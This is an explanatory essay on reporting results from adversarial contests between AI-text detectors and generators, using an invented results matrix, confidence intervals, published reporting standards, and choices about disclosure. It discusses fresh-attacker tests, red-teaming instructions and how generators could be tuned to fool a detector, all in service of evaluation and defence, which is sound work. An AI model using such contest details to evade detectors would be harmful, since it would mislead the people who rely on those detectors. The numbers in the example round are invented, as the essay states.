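Outside tests also have a serious weakness, because models outgrow them. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its test had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. This makes the results sensitive to how they are analysed. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Two models that both pass nearly every fixed task can still differ clearly when they play each other.

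*Schedule, Rank, Profile* makes this case for Game Arena and adds a way to profile each model's strengths. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game depends on six abilities, including planning, language and reasoning about what others think. Each profile combines these judgements with the model's ratings in the separate games. The profiles are still relative and rest partly on the researchers' opinions, but they could help an overseer choose which abilities to test outside the games.

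The contest may be close to a detector's real task, which is to catch material from people who are trying to evade it. A match against current generators can therefore be a more realistic test than a fixed set of old texts. If the contest's generators, topics and false-alarm rate resemble those the detector will face, its detection rate is most of what the overseer wants to know, and is more useful than its rating. That resemblance can be hard to establish. NIST's pilot used news summaries of at most 250 words, so a university that wants to check student essays would need to run the same detectors on essays.

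## Writing the report of a round

After round 3, the organisers of the invented contest have a results matrix, a set of ratings and several reasons to doubt any simple ranking. The model report below covers these in eight items, each followed by a line in italics explaining why it is included. In this example, each cell of the matrix comes from a separate set of 200 texts, nobody has run the fresh-attacker test imagined earlier, and the budgets are invented.

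### A model report

**(1) Systems, budgets and scoring.** Round 3 used frozen copies of detectors D1, D2 and D3 and generators G1, G2 and G3, stored with their settings and version numbers. Each team submitted one new system. Teams could study systems from earlier rounds, but not the test texts or their newest opponent. Each detector judged each text once, using a threshold that flagged 10 of the same 200 human texts (a 5% false-alarm rate). Each score is the share of one generator's texts that one detector flagged.

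*Nobody could repeat the round without these details, and Zheng and colleagues found that changes in settings can move a rating by hundreds of points.*

(2) Results. Each cell gives the number of texts caught out of 200, the detection rate and its 95% interval.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 160, 80% (74–86) | 100, 50% (43–57) | 60, 30% (24–36) |
| **D2** | 190, 95% (92–98) | 160, 80% (74–86) | 100, 50% (43–57) |
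| **D3** | 140, 70% (64–76) | 190, 95% (92–98) | 160, 80% (74–86) |

*Readers can recompute the averages and ratings from these counts.*

(3) Results against old opponents changed for both sides. D3 caught 15 percentage points more of G2's texts than D2 did and 30 points more of G3's, but 25 points fewer of G1's. G3 got more texts past every detector than G2 did. It also got more past D1 and D2 than G1 did, but fewer past D3.

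*The score between the newest systems, 80% in every round, can't show any of this.*

(4) Ratings. With the average of the four older systems held at 1000, the ratings are D3 1270, D2 1221, G3 1133, D1 1001, G2 913 and G1 864. D3 leads D2 by 49 points, with a 95% interval from −15 to 113. The ratings leave 39% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, whereas noise alone would leave less than 2%. The worst prediction is that D3 catches 91% of G1's texts, when it catches 70%.

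*Without the unexplained share, readers would take the ratings for a full summary of the matrix.*

(5) On plain averages, detector D3 leads D2 by 82% to 75%, but adding a duplicate of G1 to the pool puts D2 ahead by 80% to 79%. Nash averaging gives both detectors 74.5%, with or without the duplicate.

*Readers should know if one repeated entry can change who comes first.*

(6) The anchors are D1, D2, G1 and G2, which also played in round 2. Since then G1's rating has risen by 116 points and D1's by 5, while G2's has fallen by about 90 and D2's by 31. All four systems are frozen, so these changes come from their new opponents. The contest had no outside anchors.

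*Someone comparing two editions might otherwise conclude that D2 had got worse.*

(7) Nobody ran a fresh-attacker test, in which a new generator is trained against the frozen D3. The lowest detection rate so far is 70%, against G1, and a new generator could push it lower. The organisers make no claim about how D3 would do against an attacker who had studied it.

*If the organisers left this item out, readers might assume that D3 had passed such a test.*

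(8) Entries and withdrawals. D3 and G3 joined, and nobody withdrew. The same two teams have taken part in all three rounds.

*Averages can move when the entrants change, even if no system does.*

### What one interval covers

The interval for D3 against G1 comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 70% ± 6.4 points.

NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance. Two apply here. The first is D3's detection rate on these 200 texts. It caught 140 of them, and if it always gives the same verdict on the same text, that number has no margin of error. The second is D3's detection rate on all the texts that G1 might produce under the same conditions, and the interval is for this rate. Someone who reran the match on 200 new texts should get a result between 61% and 79% about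 95% of the time. That range is wider than the interval because chance affects both runs.

Neither range allows for error in the threshold. D3 flagged 10 of 200 human texts, so its true false-alarm rate could be about 2% to 8%. The interval would also be too narrow if many of the texts shared a topic.

### Three tempting headlines

| Tempting headline | What the results support |
|---|---|
| "Detection is holding steady" | In each round, the newest detector caught 80% of the newest generator's texts, but both sides changed between rounds. |
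| "D3 is the best detector" | D3 has the highest average against these three generators, but D2 catches more of G1's texts. |
| "G1 is obsolete" | D1 and D2 catch most of G1's texts, but D3 misses 30% of them, more than it misses from G2 or G3. |

The first headline would mislead anyone still using D1, which caught 80% of the newest generator's texts in round 1 but catches only 30% now. The second is fair advice for someone who expects only texts like G2's and G3's. Organisers who believed the third might drop G1 from the next round, and the results would then no longer show D3's weakness, even though nobody had fixed it.

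Claims also tend to lose their qualifications in the summary. In the NIST pilot report, Iyer and colleagues hedge their claim about better discriminators in the results section but not in the abstract. It would be safer to write in the abstract that the share of near-perfect scores rose in each round, while the test sets and the mix of teams also changed.

### Five questions for someone else's report

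| Question | What a missing answer means |
|---|---|
| Which exact systems met, who joined or left, and how many versions did each team try? | A change since the last round may come from different entrants, and the top score may be partly luck. |
| What counted as a success, at what false-alarm rate and on how many items? | A high score may come with many false alarms, and a small lead may be noise. |
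| How did the new systems do against old opponents? | Nobody can tell which side improved. |
| Does the order change if one opponent appears twice or drops out? | The ranking applies only to that exact set of opponents. |
| Did anyone train a new attacker against the frozen system, and with what budget and instructions? | There is no evidence about the worst case. |

The last question is about the attackers' instructions because, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of risk named in them shifts the results by about as much as the choice of target model. If red-teamers find few problems of a kind they weren't asked to look for, that is weak evidence that the problems are absent.

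The NIST pilot report answers the first question well. Its appendix lists every submission number by team, so a reader can correct an error in the table of near-perfect detections, where the headings over the two columns of submission numbers are swapped. Number 186, for example, appears in the table as a discriminator, but the appendix lists it as a generator.

The report is weaker on the results. The last round had almost 8,000 pairings of a generator with a discriminator, and most appear only as coloured cells in a chart. Iyer and colleagues give exact figures for 68 of them, chosen because one side did extremely well. Readers can't fit ratings or check for cycles from those 68, so they can't answer the third and fourth questions.

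### Published reporting standards

Several groups have published reporting guidance since 2025, but none of the documents described here was written for a contest in which both sides keep changing. The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and treats red-teaming as a separate kind of evaluation. Much of the checklist would still suit a contest, including the number of test items, the exact model version, the number of runs and the margin of error.

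McCaslin and colleagues also ask evaluators to state what would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote this down in advance. The contest's organisers could announce before round 4 that they will stop calling D3 an improvement on D2 if it does worse on average against generators that neither team has seen.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework based on 52 papers on evaluation practice. The framework classifies each score by up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric, but has no level for the opponent. D2's scores of 95% against G1 and 50% against G3 would therefore look like conflicting measurements of the same thing unless the organisers recorded each generator as a separate part of the test.

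Reuel and colleagues also checked more than 100,000 published results, and their findings are a strong reason for fuller reports. The published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

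Official guidance has mostly started with simpler tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, with guidance on other kinds of evaluation expected later. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, covers neither red-teaming nor the interpretation of results.

A planned ISO/IEC specification for red-teaming covers definitions, attack methods and how to plan and carry out an assessment. A companion ISO/IEC document on text-generating systems would add advice on interpreting and documenting results. Both were still under development in January 2026, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

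### What to publish and what to hold back

The organisers could publish everything, including all 1,800 machine-written texts and each detector's score on each one. Outsiders could then spot a wrong label, a detector with its scores reversed or a result that depends on a single topic. But the next round's teams could train on the published texts.

There is a much better case for publishing the matrix straight away than for publishing the texts. The matrix mostly helps teams improve their detectors. For example, D4's team might study how G1 writes, so that D4 catches new texts from G1. Publishing the 200 old texts would let D4 learn to recognise those particular texts, which would spoil the test without improving the detector.

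NIST has tried both openness and secrecy. In the pilot, it gave detector teams the unlabelled test texts and updated a public leaderboard after every successful submission. It also showed generator teams how well its own baseline detector caught their summaries. A team could have kept revising its generator until its summaries fooled that one detector, although there is no evidence that any team did.

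For the 2026 text contest, NIST will keep the test set hidden throughout and may never release all of it. Teams get a separate labelled set for development and must describe their systems and training data. NIST will publish a summary of the results with team names, but participants may not advertise their standing. Keeping the test set hidden protects it well, and NAAIMES likewise notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that systems have trained on them. But outsiders then have to trust NIST's labels and calculations, and even careful organisers make mistakes, such as the swapped headings in the pilot report.

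In a newer programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) also runs models on data that their developers can't see, but it promises to publish more detail about the results: the dataset's name, the task, the model, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. When the programme launched in July, it had three tests and results from one model, so it is too early to judge.

Kwok and colleagues took the open approach with DataTrace, the contest in which a solver looks for planted faults in data pipelines. They released the code and data, and kept the frozen leaderboard separate from the process that generates new tasks. That process admits a task only if the fault reproduces, the cause can be found and the evidence trail isn't trivial. The grader accepts only one evidence trail per task, and they acknowledge that the grader may give too little credit for valid alternatives. Because the code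 and data are open, outsiders can look for such cases. New tasks can replace any that later models have trained on.

The organisers of a text-detection contest can easily replace the machine-written texts by running the frozen generators again. New human writing is harder to get, so they should keep the human texts private longest. They could publish the model report and full matrix immediately, and release the machine-written texts after round 4, when new ones have replaced them.

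In the meantime, an independent evaluator could check the hidden material. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for details too sensitive to publish, with the evaluator's statement included in the report. The evaluator could rerun a few matches, such as D3 against G1, and check whether the results fall within the expected range.

Organisers should take more care in publishing the matrix if people already rely on one of the systems. Attackers who see the 70% will learn that G1's methods work fairly well against D3. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes conventional security testing as a joint effort in which the testers demonstrate a weakness and the system's owner works with them to fix it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar coordinated disclosure for AI, with standard templates for reporting flaws. The organisers could tell D3's team first and withhold that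 cell for a fixed period. They should mark the cell as withheld and give its publication date, and they shouldn't publish an average or rating for D3 that leaves out its worst result.
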